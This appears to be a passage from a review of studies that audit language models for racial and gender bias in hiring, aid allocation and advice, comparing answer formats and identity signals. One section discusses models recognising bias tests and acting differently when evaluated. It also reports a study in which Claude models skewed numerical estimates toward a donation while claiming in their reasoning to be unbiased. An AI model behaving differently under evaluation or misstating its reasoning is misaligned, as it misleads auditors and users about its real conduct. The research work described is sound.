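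In the second task, the models recommended a salary for one candidate at a time. Given a short biography, both models offered women less than men in nearly every occupation with a significant gap. The average gap was 0.7% for GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3. When the models chose among candidates, Black men were the most frequent choice in only one occupation for GPT-3.5 and two for Llama 3, but both models offered them higher salaries than White men in 16 of 28 occupations.

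The models chose from bare names but set most salaries after reading a biography, so the answer format was not the only difference between the tasks. When Nghiem and colleagues ran the salary task without biographies, GPT-3.5 showed a significant gender gap in only 4 of 28 occupations, and it favoured women in three of them. Its preference for men in salaries therefore appeared only with biographies. Llama 3 is a better example of a reversal, because it offered women less in 11 of the 12 occupations with a significant gap even when it saw only names.

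The two tasks also measure different things. An employer could prefer to hire women and still pay them less, so the results don't contradict each other. But an auditor who ran only one task could not have predicted the result of the other.

### FairFund-Bench

Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that audits disagree largely because they use different formats. To test this, Lukk put the same 600 requests for help with medical costs, rent or education through three formats. Lukk wrote 75 templates for the requests by hand, guided by statistics from about 1.3 million GoFundMe fundraising campaigns, and combined them with names from four racial groups and two genders. The 14 models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

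The templates also varied the stated cause of the person's need. In one rent request, someone without a car has lost most of their shifts at work. One version doesn't explain why they have no car, and in another the cause is an accident. In a third, they put off engine repairs until the car broke down. In a fourth, they crashed after drinking, and in the fifth they did the same but have since started counselling.

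The models had three tasks:

- **Rate:** give a single request a priority from 1 to 5
- **Rank:** put two, four or five requests in order of priority, without ties
- **Allocate:** divide $10,000 among the same sets of requests

Lukk calls each set of requests a bundle. In a transparent bundle about race, the same request appears four times under names such as Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. In a disguised bundle, each name comes with a different story, so the prompt does not look like a bias test. Across the disguised bundles, each racial group appears equally often with each story and in each position, so differences between stories and positions cancel out in the averages.

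The direction of the racial gap depended on the task:

| Group compared with White claimants | Rated singly, in points | Ranked together, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Ahead by 0.09 | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | Ahead by 0.06 | Behind by 0.044, though the 95% interval includes zero |
| Asian | Ahead by 0.05 | Behind by 0.067 |

Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage in ratings to a disadvantage in rankings, and the 95% interval for their ratings advantage started at just 0.005 points. Black claimants lost their advantage but did not end up at a disadvantage. All of these effects are small. A penalty of 0.067 positions means that an Asian name moves a claimant down one place in about 15 rankings.

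The results also don't show whether the change came from ranking itself or from the presence of other claimants, because the models always rated requests one at a time and always ranked them in groups. Having the models rate several requests in one prompt would have helped separate the two explanations.

Comparing transparent and disguised bundles is cleaner because the task, dividing money, stays the same. In transparent bundles, where requests differed only in race or gender, most models gave everyone an equal share almost every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in about a third of the bundles that varied race. In disguised bundles, the typical model split the money equally 2% of the time for race and 28% for gender.

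The average racial gap in money accordingly rose from $36 in transparent bundles to $121 in disguised ones, where the average claimant received $2,500. The average gender gap rose from $25 to $102, with an average share of $5,000. These figures don't show which group was favoured, because Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so gaps in opposite directions did not cancel out. This method also counts random variation as a gap. Such variation is absent when models split the money equally but can be large in disguised bundles, so some of the increase from $36 to $121 may be noise.

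The ranking task did not allow ties, so models had no valid way to treat everyone equally. Some gave tied ranks anyway, in 6.8% of transparent bundles about race and 13.6% of those about gender. In disguised bundles, the rates were 0.06% and 2.4%. Lukk left these answers out of the main analysis, but including them changed the Asian penalty only from 0.067 to 0.065 positions.

The cause of a person's need had a much larger effect than the person's name. In sets of five requests, where the average share was $2,000, the models gave:

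- $469 more to people whose need had an outside cause than to people who had caused it through an ordinary mistake
- $691 more to people who had made an ordinary mistake than to people with a stigmatised cause, such as drink-driving
- $795 more to people with a stigmatised cause if they were taking steps to change

Grok 4.20 raised the last figure considerably by giving an extra $3,508 for taking steps to change. The other 13 models averaged about $590. The direction was nearly always the same across models and tasks, unlike that of the racial gaps. The models also rarely split the money equally when only the cause differed, even though these bundles were just as transparent. The next section covers whether they recognised the tests about race and gender or saw no relevant difference between the claimants.

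### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran mainly wanted to find out whether Lukk's reversal also occurs outside charity; their test of paraphrased instructions was a side experiment. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. The requests covered job applications, credit applications and emergency medical cases. For each domain, they combined 12 profiles with the 40 names Lukk had used.

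The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked sets of four. Some sets repeated one profile under four names. In the disguised sets, the four profiles differed in quality, and each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed tied ranks, because they thought a forced order among identical applications would reflect little except position.

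Before collecting the data, they chose one main test: whether the gap between Black and White job applicants would change direction between ratings and rankings. It did not, and the difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to +0.17). They had also planned 36 comparisons, one for each of four demographic contrasts in each domain and format, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

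| Hiring task | Estimated difference between Black and White applicants | 95% interval (positive favours Black applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Black applicants ahead by 0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | Black applicants behind by 0.2 pp | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Disguised ranking | Black applicants ahead by 0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The interval for rankings includes penalties more than twice as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, so this result can't show that there is no penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore had each model rank 600 more disguised sets of job applicants and ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a preset margin, in this case Lukk's 0.067 positions. With all 750 sets, the estimate was 0.008 positions in favour of Black applicants, and the test ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052. They disclose that they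 decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, but they fixed the margin before collecting it.

A second equivalence test used Lukk's rating advantage of 0.09 points for Black claimants as its margin. In hiring, it ruled out any advantage above 0.084 points, just inside the margin. But the best estimate was still an advantage about half the size of Lukk's, and four of the five models showed an advantage in the same direction. The advantage was almost the same in lending, at 0.045 points, and close to zero in triage. The rating part of Lukk's result may therefore be real but smaller in these domains.

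Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them:

| Planted disparity, in standard deviations | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found planted disparities of 0.25 or more but could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. Lukk's Asian penalty is about 0.06 standard deviations in a ranking of four, so the planted disparities provide little evidence against an effect of that size, and the equivalence tests provide much stronger evidence.

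List position had a measurable effect here too. The first candidate in a disguised set gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The interval for the difference includes zero, so position may not matter more than identity for these models. The position effect is much weaker than the one in Rozado's forced choices, perhaps because the profiles differed in quality and the models were newer.

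Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the yes-or-no and ranking tasks with models answering through a function call, a structured message with fixed fields, and again found no clear gap between Black and White applicants. Models in automated systems often pass their decisions to other software this way instead of writing text.

### What the test rules out

The results are good evidence that the five models don't penalise Black job applicants in rankings by as much as 0.067 positions, at least when the models can declare ties. They don't rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage, where the smallest effects the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions.

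These results also leave open whether Asian applicants face a penalty. Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants and no clear effect for Black claimants, but the main test and the equivalence test both compared Black applicants with White ones. For Asian job applicants, the interval for the difference between the formats ran from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations, easily wide enough to include a reversal as small as Lukk's.

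Vohra and Ravikiran reran some of Lukk's original aid requests on their five models to see whether the newer models had stopped showing the effect. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions behind White claimants, and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher. Both results match Lukk's in direction, but both intervals include zero, so they are a hint, rather than a replication, that something about the aid requests matters, such as their subject or how Lukk constructed them.

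Allowing ties could explain part of the difference between the studies, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, but probably not much of it. They recalculated Lukk's Asian penalty separately for each kind of bundle and found a penalty of 0.050 positions in transparent bundles and 0.075 in disguised ones. If forced choices between identical requests had caused the penalty, it should have been larger in the transparent bundles. Models also almost never broke Lukk's rules to give a tie in a disguised bundle, and they never tied a whole disguised bundle in the later study, which allowed ties.

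How much the compared items differ in quality may matter more. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets mixed strong and weak profiles, so a slight bias would rarely have changed the order. Lukk's stories were meant to be roughly interchangeable, so a name had more chance to change the result. The planted disparities can't test this explanation because they were added to the rankings after the models had answered. An auditor could test it by having the same models rank job applicants of nearly equal quality, with different work histories to disguise the comparison.

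## What changes when a model can tell it is being tested for bias

A prompt that lists the same application four times under four names looks like a bias test. Companies train their models not to discriminate, and published bias tests are easy to find online, so a model may treat such a prompt more carefully than an ordinary one. Audits would then understate the bias people face in real use. This could explain why most models in FairFund-Bench split money equally when requests differed only in race or gender, but rarely did so when the stories differed too.

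### Making a prompt look more like a bias test

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested whether prompts that resemble bias tests change the pronouns models use. (This is not the Gao whose team audited fourteen models on résumés.) The prompts described a person by a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and the researchers measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". The prompts contained no names, so this was not an identity-swap audit.

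They gave six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, four kinds of task: continuing a description, giving the first word that comes to mind, choosing the next word from a list, and choosing a sentence from a list. They also varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. Only the word-association task had all four versions:

| | No instruction | Instruction |
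|---|---|---|
| Gender not mentioned | "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear [attribute] is" | "What word immediately comes to mind when you hear [attribute]? The word is:" |
| Gender mentioned | "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind when I hear [attribute] is" | "What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind when you hear [attribute]? The pronoun is:" |

Choosing from a list requires an instruction, so some combinations were impossible, and the four tasks had 11 versions in all.

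To compare two versions, Gao and Kreiss took the share of each pronoun *g* under each version and calculated

distance = ½ × Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

Suppose a model's shares are 60% "he", 25% "she" and 15% "they" under one version, and 30%, 30% and 40% under the other. The differences are 30, 5 and 25 points. The distance is half their sum, or 0.30, which means 30% of the probability has moved from one pronoun to another. The distance ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for a complete change.

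For most models the average distance was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, with an average distance of around 0.6, but it had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The distance does not show the direction of the change, so Gao and Kreiss also looked at each pronoun separately. The versions that looked more like tests made "they" more likely and "he" less likely in all six models, while the change for "she" varied. Only 1.5% of the answers that began with "they" went on to state a gender, so the models were not just stating it later.

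Some of this shift probably has causes other than the model recognising a test. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different question from asking for a word, so the answers should differ. The multiple-choice prompts printed in the paper also offer different options. The version that doesn't mention gender includes "She", which the version that mentions gender replaces with "They". If the models saw the options as printed, this difference alone would have produced some of the shift towards "they" in that task.

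In a second, cleaner experiment, Gao and Kreiss added the words "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of each prompt in an earlier test by Onorati and colleagues, which asks questions such as whether women or men prefer a certain subject. They tested four sizes of Flan-T5, an older family of Google models. A positive score means the answers lean towards the stereotype. Diversity is close to 0 when a model nearly always gives the same answer and close to 1 when it gives both answers equally often.

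| Model | Bias score: original / with label | Diversity of answers: original / with label |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 0.40 / 0.07 | 0.63 / 0.25 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.42 / −0.10 | 0.68 / 0.41 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.85 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.53 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.96 / 0.35 |

The label cut the bias score in every model and slightly reversed it in one. A second set of questions gave the same pattern, with Flan-T5 large's score falling from 0.35 to −0.14. But the answers also became more uniform, so part of the drop may come from repetition rather than less bias. A model that answers "women" to every question shows no stereotype, because it treats mathematics and art alike.

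Gao and Kreiss also changed a test by Dong and colleagues in which models complete a description of a person. Adding the words "while inferring the described person's gender" lowered all three of the test's bias measures in Llama 2 and Vicuna models.

### Token probabilities and forced choices

An auditor can measure a model's preference between pronouns by reading the probability it gives to each possible next word, or by having it answer and counting its choices. Gao and Kreiss did both, with ten answers per prompt, and the counts changed more than the probabilities from one version of a prompt to another. They describe this as choices exaggerating bias, but they compared how much each measure changed between prompts, not how much bias it showed under any one prompt.

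Rewording a prompt can change a model's choices more than its probabilities because each answer has to be one word or another. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of "he" from 55% to 45% and raises "they" from 45% to 55%. The distance between the old and new probabilities is 0.10. If the model always writes the more likely word, it switches from "he" every time to "they" every time, and the distance between its old and new choices is 1.

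Small samples add to the difference. If a model uses "he" and "they" equally often, the share of "he" in two sets of ten answers to the same prompt will differ by about 0.18 on average, just by chance. Comparing the model's probabilities avoids this chance variation and reveals slight preferences that rarely affect an answer. But users only see the answers, so an auditor who wants to know what happens to applicants should count choices and collect far more than ten answers.

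### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from ordinary use. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random ordinary transcript, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Devbunova (2026) reports in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that the best models scored about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

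Smaller open models do worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 37 of them with 500 chat transcripts. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than guessing. The best, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people on the same kind of transcript. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger added about 0.07.

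Much of this ability seems to come from recognizing a format. Devbunova built a dataset that separates a prompt's purpose from its layout, partly by rewriting real users' requests as exam questions. Nayan and colleagues found that on this dataset the best model scored only 0.622 and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing.

Devbunova trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained to tell exam questions from chats mistook 94.5% of user requests rewritten in an exam layout for evaluations. This error fell to 7.2% when the training data included both layouts for both purposes. The lower figure may overstate how well the model represents purpose, because all the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats and the probe could have learned to recognise their topics.

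### Does recognition go with a smaller gap?

In 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran measured both how often five models recognized bias tests and the demographic gaps in their answers. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked it to choose the most likely purpose from five options, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias. For requests to judge a single application, the share of "fairness test" answers ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

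If recognition suppresses bias, models that recognise more tests should have smaller gaps. Gemini did have the smallest gap in ratings between Black and White job applicants, at 0.01 standard deviations in favour of White applicants. But Kimi K3 and Sonnet had the same gap, 0.04 in favour of Black applicants, even though their measured recognition rates were 69% and 10%. Five models are too few to show a relationship, and the question about purpose was a poor measure of recognition.

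Vohra and Ravikiran discovered this by also asking the question without any options:

| Set of four applications | "Fairness test" chosen from a list | Fairness test mentioned in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
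| Different applications, names of one race and gender | 74% | 5% |

The last row is a control with no racial or gender difference to test, yet the models picked "fairness test" from the list about three-quarters of the time. The list evidently prompted that answer, so the 70% for disguised audits is not evidence that the models recognized them as tests. The open answers may instead understate how often the models suspected a test, since a model could suspect one without mentioning it. Vohra and Ravikiran also scored these answers with a keyword rule that they had not validated.

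A model that can name the purpose of a test when asked may not have thought about it while judging the applications, and if it did, the thought may not have affected its decision. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle this either, because the reasoning can be wrong about how the model reached its answer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would get a donation if the estimate fell on a certain side of a threshold. Claude models often revised their estimates until the donation would be made, while stating in their reasoning that they were giving an honest, unbiased figure.

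Changing what the model is told and seeing whether its behaviour changes, as Gao and Kreiss did with their label, is more informative. Instructions to be fair reduce bias in some models but not in others. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores when the label named a more capable model. An instruction to give fair ratings removed this bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice for people in India, found that an instruction to be fair reduced demographic bias in many models but clearly increased it in GLM 5.1 when the prompts were in English. These results are only indirect evidence about the effect of recognising a test, because an instruction to be fair doesn't tell a model that it is being tested.

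### Three explanations of equal treatment

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits in FairFund-Bench. The models may have inferred that they were being tested and adjusted their answers. They may have repeated a response learned from similar prompts, without inferring the prompt's purpose. Or they may have split the money equally because identical needs deserve identical help.

Gao and Kreiss favour a learned response as the explanation for their results. If text about gender bias in a model's training data differs from other text, a prompt that resembles it will produce different answers, even if the model is unaware of being tested. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) raises a similar problem for psychology experiments repeated on models. Training data includes descriptions of famous experiments and their results, so a model may recognise the experiment and behave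 as a subject is supposed to.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, provide some evidence that training can teach such responses. They collected ratings from eleven models and several thousand ratings from human survey respondents, using the same descriptions of people. The descriptions varied many attributes at once, which makes a survey's purpose less obvious to humans. In one task, respondents acted as landlords and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People in Germany rated trans women 0.21 points below men. Llama 3.1 70B rated trans women 0.18 points below men before instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and 0.05 points above men after it.

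Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger favourable answers learned during this later training. They did not test this directly, and Mistral 7B was an exception, favouring trans women by about the same amount before and after tuning. They also point out that the models still gave stereotyped answers on BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark. But BBQ also names social groups openly, so a reaction to certain words can't by itself explain why the two tests disagree.

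The simplest explanation is that the models treat equal cases equally, and it fits the results for identical applications well. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested declared a tie in every set that differed only in race, and also in every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. But they described the hobby sets as fairness tests just as often as the race sets, so these results can't show whether the models declared ties because they recognised a test or because they saw that the applications were otherwise the same.

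Lukk has two arguments against the simplest explanation. First, equally transparent prompts about the cause of a person's need rarely led to equal splits. But a cause, unlike a name, can reasonably affect who deserves help. Second, a principle of equal treatment should also hold in disguised prompts, where the gaps were larger. But when the stories differ, the requests are no longer obviously the same, so the model has to weigh them. A slight bias can then affect the result even if the model hasn't detected a test.

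Equal merit is therefore enough to explain the equal splits and ties. It can't explain why adding the words "Gender Bias Test:" changed Flan-T5's answers, because the question itself stayed the same. Something about the prompt's resemblance to a test affected those answers, either through inference or through a learned response.

### How to separate the explanations

An auditor could separate the explanations by changing the signs of a test and the similarity of the applications independently:

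| Change to the audit | If the model infers a test | If it repeats a learned response | If it treats equal merit equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a disguised set as a fairness audit | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks if the label resembles familiar tests | Gap stays the same |
| Add a clue that no published bias test contains, such as a sender's address in an audit department | Gap shrinks | Gap stays the same | Gap stays the same |
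| Show identical applications with a plausible reason, such as an accidental double submission | Equal treatment may weaken | Equal treatment may weaken | Equal treatment continues |
| Retrain the model without bias tests in its data | Equal treatment mostly continues | Equal treatment weakens | Equal treatment continues |

The last experiment needs a model whose whole training process is public, and Lukk suggests OLMo. Public weights alone are not enough, because they don't show what the model was trained on.

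Researchers could also change the model's internal activity without changing the prompt. Devbunova describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently during evaluations, then suppressed that behaviour by removing one pattern of internal activity. If a similar change widened the gap between Black and White applicants in an ordinary model, recognition of the test would be a likely cause of the smaller gap seen before the change. Researchers would first have to show that the pattern tracks a prompt's purpose and not its layout, which Devbunova's first probe failed to do.

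## How the choice of identity signal changes the result

In the furniture shop example, the model can infer that Lakisha Washington is probably Black only from her name. The auditor could instead state her race, write her application in African American English, or have her chat with the model before it judges her. These all signal the same group, but a model may recognise some more easily than others. Each also carries other information about her, such as her class, her region or her style of writing.

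### Names as signals of class

Two names can be equally likely to belong to a Black child and still suggest different social classes. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) reports New York birth records in which about 92% of children named DaQuan and about 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

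Gaddis asked nearly 7,900 people online what race they associated with various names. They were less likely to see a name as Black if it was common among highly educated Black mothers' children, as with Jalen and Nia, than among less educated Black mothers' children, as with DaShawn and Tanisha. An auditor who keeps only the names that people reliably recognise as Black will therefore tend to keep names that also suggest a lower class.

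Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 people and found that respondents assumed people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. When one survey stated the person's education, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class, although the difference was much smaller when the person had an Ivy League degree. Listing qualifications on a résumé probably reduces a name's class signal without removing it.

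Researchers disagree about whether the class signals in names distort audits. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign of this in their results. Butler and Homola tested the same concern with a large set of names in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, and Crabtree and colleagues cite their work as evidence that class signals don't affect how people respond. Both sides could be right, since people can associate a name with a class without acting on it. But these studies tested people, and a language model could behave differently.

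Names also suggest things other than class. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and the ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. An audit that uses one or two names per group could easily measure the effect of one of these differences instead of race.

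### Dialect and stated race

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that a model could describe Black people favorably when a prompt named their race but unfavorably when it only showed their dialect. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard English. For example, they changed a tweet beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" to "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and measured which adjectives the model was likely to produce next. They got similar results with unrelated tweets in each dialect.

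People had rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training had included human feedback on its answers:

| Average rating of the model's strongest associations | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt shows African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The associations with stated race became much more positive, while those with dialect barely changed. This fits the suggestion that later training teaches models to respond favourably to words that name a group, since a tweet in dialect contains none of those words.

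Dialect also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a single text from the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had already been convicted of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not explain the stereotypes.

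This is strong evidence that dialect influenced these models, but the models are old and courts don't decide cases from a single tweet. A follow-up, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), had models rate the people who wrote such tweets either one at a time or in pairs, and found more bias in pairs. The effect of a dialect therefore also depends on the answer format.

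### Four signals on the same questions

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of identity signal by adding them to the same requests for advice. They expanded a question set compiled by Kearney and colleagues into 4,440 questions about whether to seek medical care, 5,000 about what salary to ask for and 5,000 about whether someone had been treated illegally. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

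| Signal | How the model received it | Versions of each question |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A memory note such as "User name is Tyrone" | 600, from three lists of names |
| Stated identity | A memory note such as "User is a Black male" | 23 |
| Earlier conversation | A real person's chat with a model, placed before the question | 400, from two datasets |
| Dialect | The question itself, translated into African American English | 1 |

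The prompts, including the plain questions, totaled 14.8 million. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. A language model did the translations. A native speaker of African American English reviewed all 546 phrases that made up the questions and corrected two.

Tonneau and colleagues first measured how much each signal moved the answer to each question:

shift = average answer with the signal − average answer without it

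They then calculated the correlation between the shifts from two signals across all the questions. A correlation near 1 means the questions with the highest shifts under one signal also had the highest shifts under the other. It doesn't mean the answers were equal. Suppose a White name changes the recommended salaries for three jobs by −$1,000, $0 and +$1,000, and a Black name changes them by −$6,000, −$5,000 and −$4,000. The shifts correlate perfectly, although the recommended salary is always $5,000 lower with the Black name.

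| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Two sets of conversations for the same race | 0.92 |
| Names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other signals | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other signals | 0.49 |
| Black and White versions of one signal | 0.98 |
| Different signals of one race | 0.66 |

Changing the kind of signal therefore altered the pattern of answers more than changing the race did. But some of this contrast would appear even if no signal had any effect. Every shift for a question is calculated by subtracting the same plain answers, and each model gave only one to three of these per question. If a plain answer happens to be too high, every signal's shift for that question will be too low, which makes the shifts correlate.

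The averages for names contain at least 100 answers per race for each question, so they have little random noise of their own. Two lists of names that had no effect would therefore correlate at almost 1. The dialect average has as much noise as the plain answers, because each question had only one translation. If *v* is the variance of that noise, the expected correlation between names with no effect and a dialect with no effect is

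v / √(v × 2v) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The measured 0.49 is lower still, so dialect seems to have a different effect from the other signals. Noise also can't explain the low figure for conversations, which had as many versions per race as a list of names. The 0.99 between name lists is inflated, so it is only weak evidence that names have a consistent effect. The 0.98 between races is inflated in the same way.

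### When the direction of the gap changed

For each signal, Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio above 1 favours Black users. They did this for nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine, the results favoured Black users with at least one signal and White users with another, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. The results for gender also reversed between signals in eight of the nine.

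Most of these reversals were between small gaps. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratios ran from 0.959 to 1.024. If White users heard that their treatment was illegal 33% of the time, the gaps would range from about 1.4 percentage points favouring White users to 0.8 favouring Black users. For its salary advice, the ratios ran from 0.999 to 1.018, which on a $90,000 salary would mean between $90 less and $1,620 more. With so many prompts, even a tiny difference can have a narrow interval. Across all nine combinations, the ratios stayed between about 0.92 and 1.08.

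The lowest ratio came from OLMo 2, which recommended salaries 8% lower when the question was in African American English. Unlike the other comparisons, this one used a White version in standard English, with no signal that the user was White.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that an audit with a single signal would misstate the direction of the racial gap in 32.4% of cases. That figure is probably too high, because they counted any difference between a signal's result and the majority result, even when one showed a gap and the other showed none. They also counted each list of names separately, which gave names more weight in the majority than dialect.

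The questions resemble ones that people ask chatbots, but the models could answer only with yes, no or a number. A real answer about unexplained weight loss would include reasons and might include questions about other symptoms. The test could not detect whether such answers differ in thoroughness or politeness.

### How strongly each signal registers

One of the two explanations that Tonneau and colleagues give is that models recognise some signals far more often than others. They had each model guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "Unknown" as an option. The table shows how often it identified users with a Black signal as Black:

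| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.2 did best on a list with names such as Jamarcus and Quanisha, and worst on one that included Naomi and Wanda. These rates are much lower than the 90% or more that Gaebler and colleagues usually found, but their applications contained signs of identity besides names.

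A bias can look smaller when the model often fails to recognise the identity signal. Suppose a model lowers the chance of a "yes" by 5 percentage points whenever it recognises a user as Black, and otherwise ignores race. With GPT-5.2's recognition rates, the measured gap would be 5.0 points for stated identity, 1.8 points for the best list of names and 0.4 points for the worst.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar pattern with seven models. They looked for differences by age, gender and race in each of eight kinds of task, making 24 combinations. Names in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24 combinations, real earlier conversations in 9, and identities stated by the user in 20.

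Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take a stated identity as a request to tailor its answer. If so, audits that state identity will exaggerate the bias that most users face, because few people state their race and gender when asking about a salary. The figure for conversations is harder to interpret because Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics, so a few unusual topics could account for differences between groups.

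### What else each signal carries

Tonneau and colleagues also suggest that signals change the prompt in ways unrelated to race. Translating a question into African American English lowered its reading level by about two-thirds of a school grade. Adding an earlier conversation raised it by about five grades and made the prompt four to seven times longer. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and advice, while the model's guess of the user's race did so in seven. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not vary reading level separately from the signals.

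OLMo 2 is the clearest case of an identity signal changing a model's answers without the model recognizing the identity. It never identified a speaker of African American English as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other models. An employer would still have to treat this as a disadvantage for people who write in that dialect, even if the model has made no inference about race.

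An earlier conversation may affect a model's advice mainly through its topic. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, put advice questions after thousands of real conversations. Where demographic groups received significantly different salary advice, the average gap between the most distant groups was $342, while recommendations after two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. Topic generally predicted the advice better than the user's identity did. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about looking for a job.

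Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can therefore disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it. Matching conversations by topic, as Tonneau and colleagues partly did, removes some of that disadvantage from the result. Matching is right for testing whether the model reacts to identity itself, but it understates the difference real users would experience.

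### When a model recognises identity but the decision doesn't change

In Chen and Xiao's test with Sydney résumés, models did the opposite of OLMo 2. They recognised ethnic background well but scored applicants almost identically. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. One version had a neutral closing section. The other 30 hinted at five ethnic backgrounds, with three levels of clarity for each background and two wordings for each level. Every version listed English as the only language, because Tan and colleagues had concluded that languages were the main clue to ethnicity in their own anonymised résumés.

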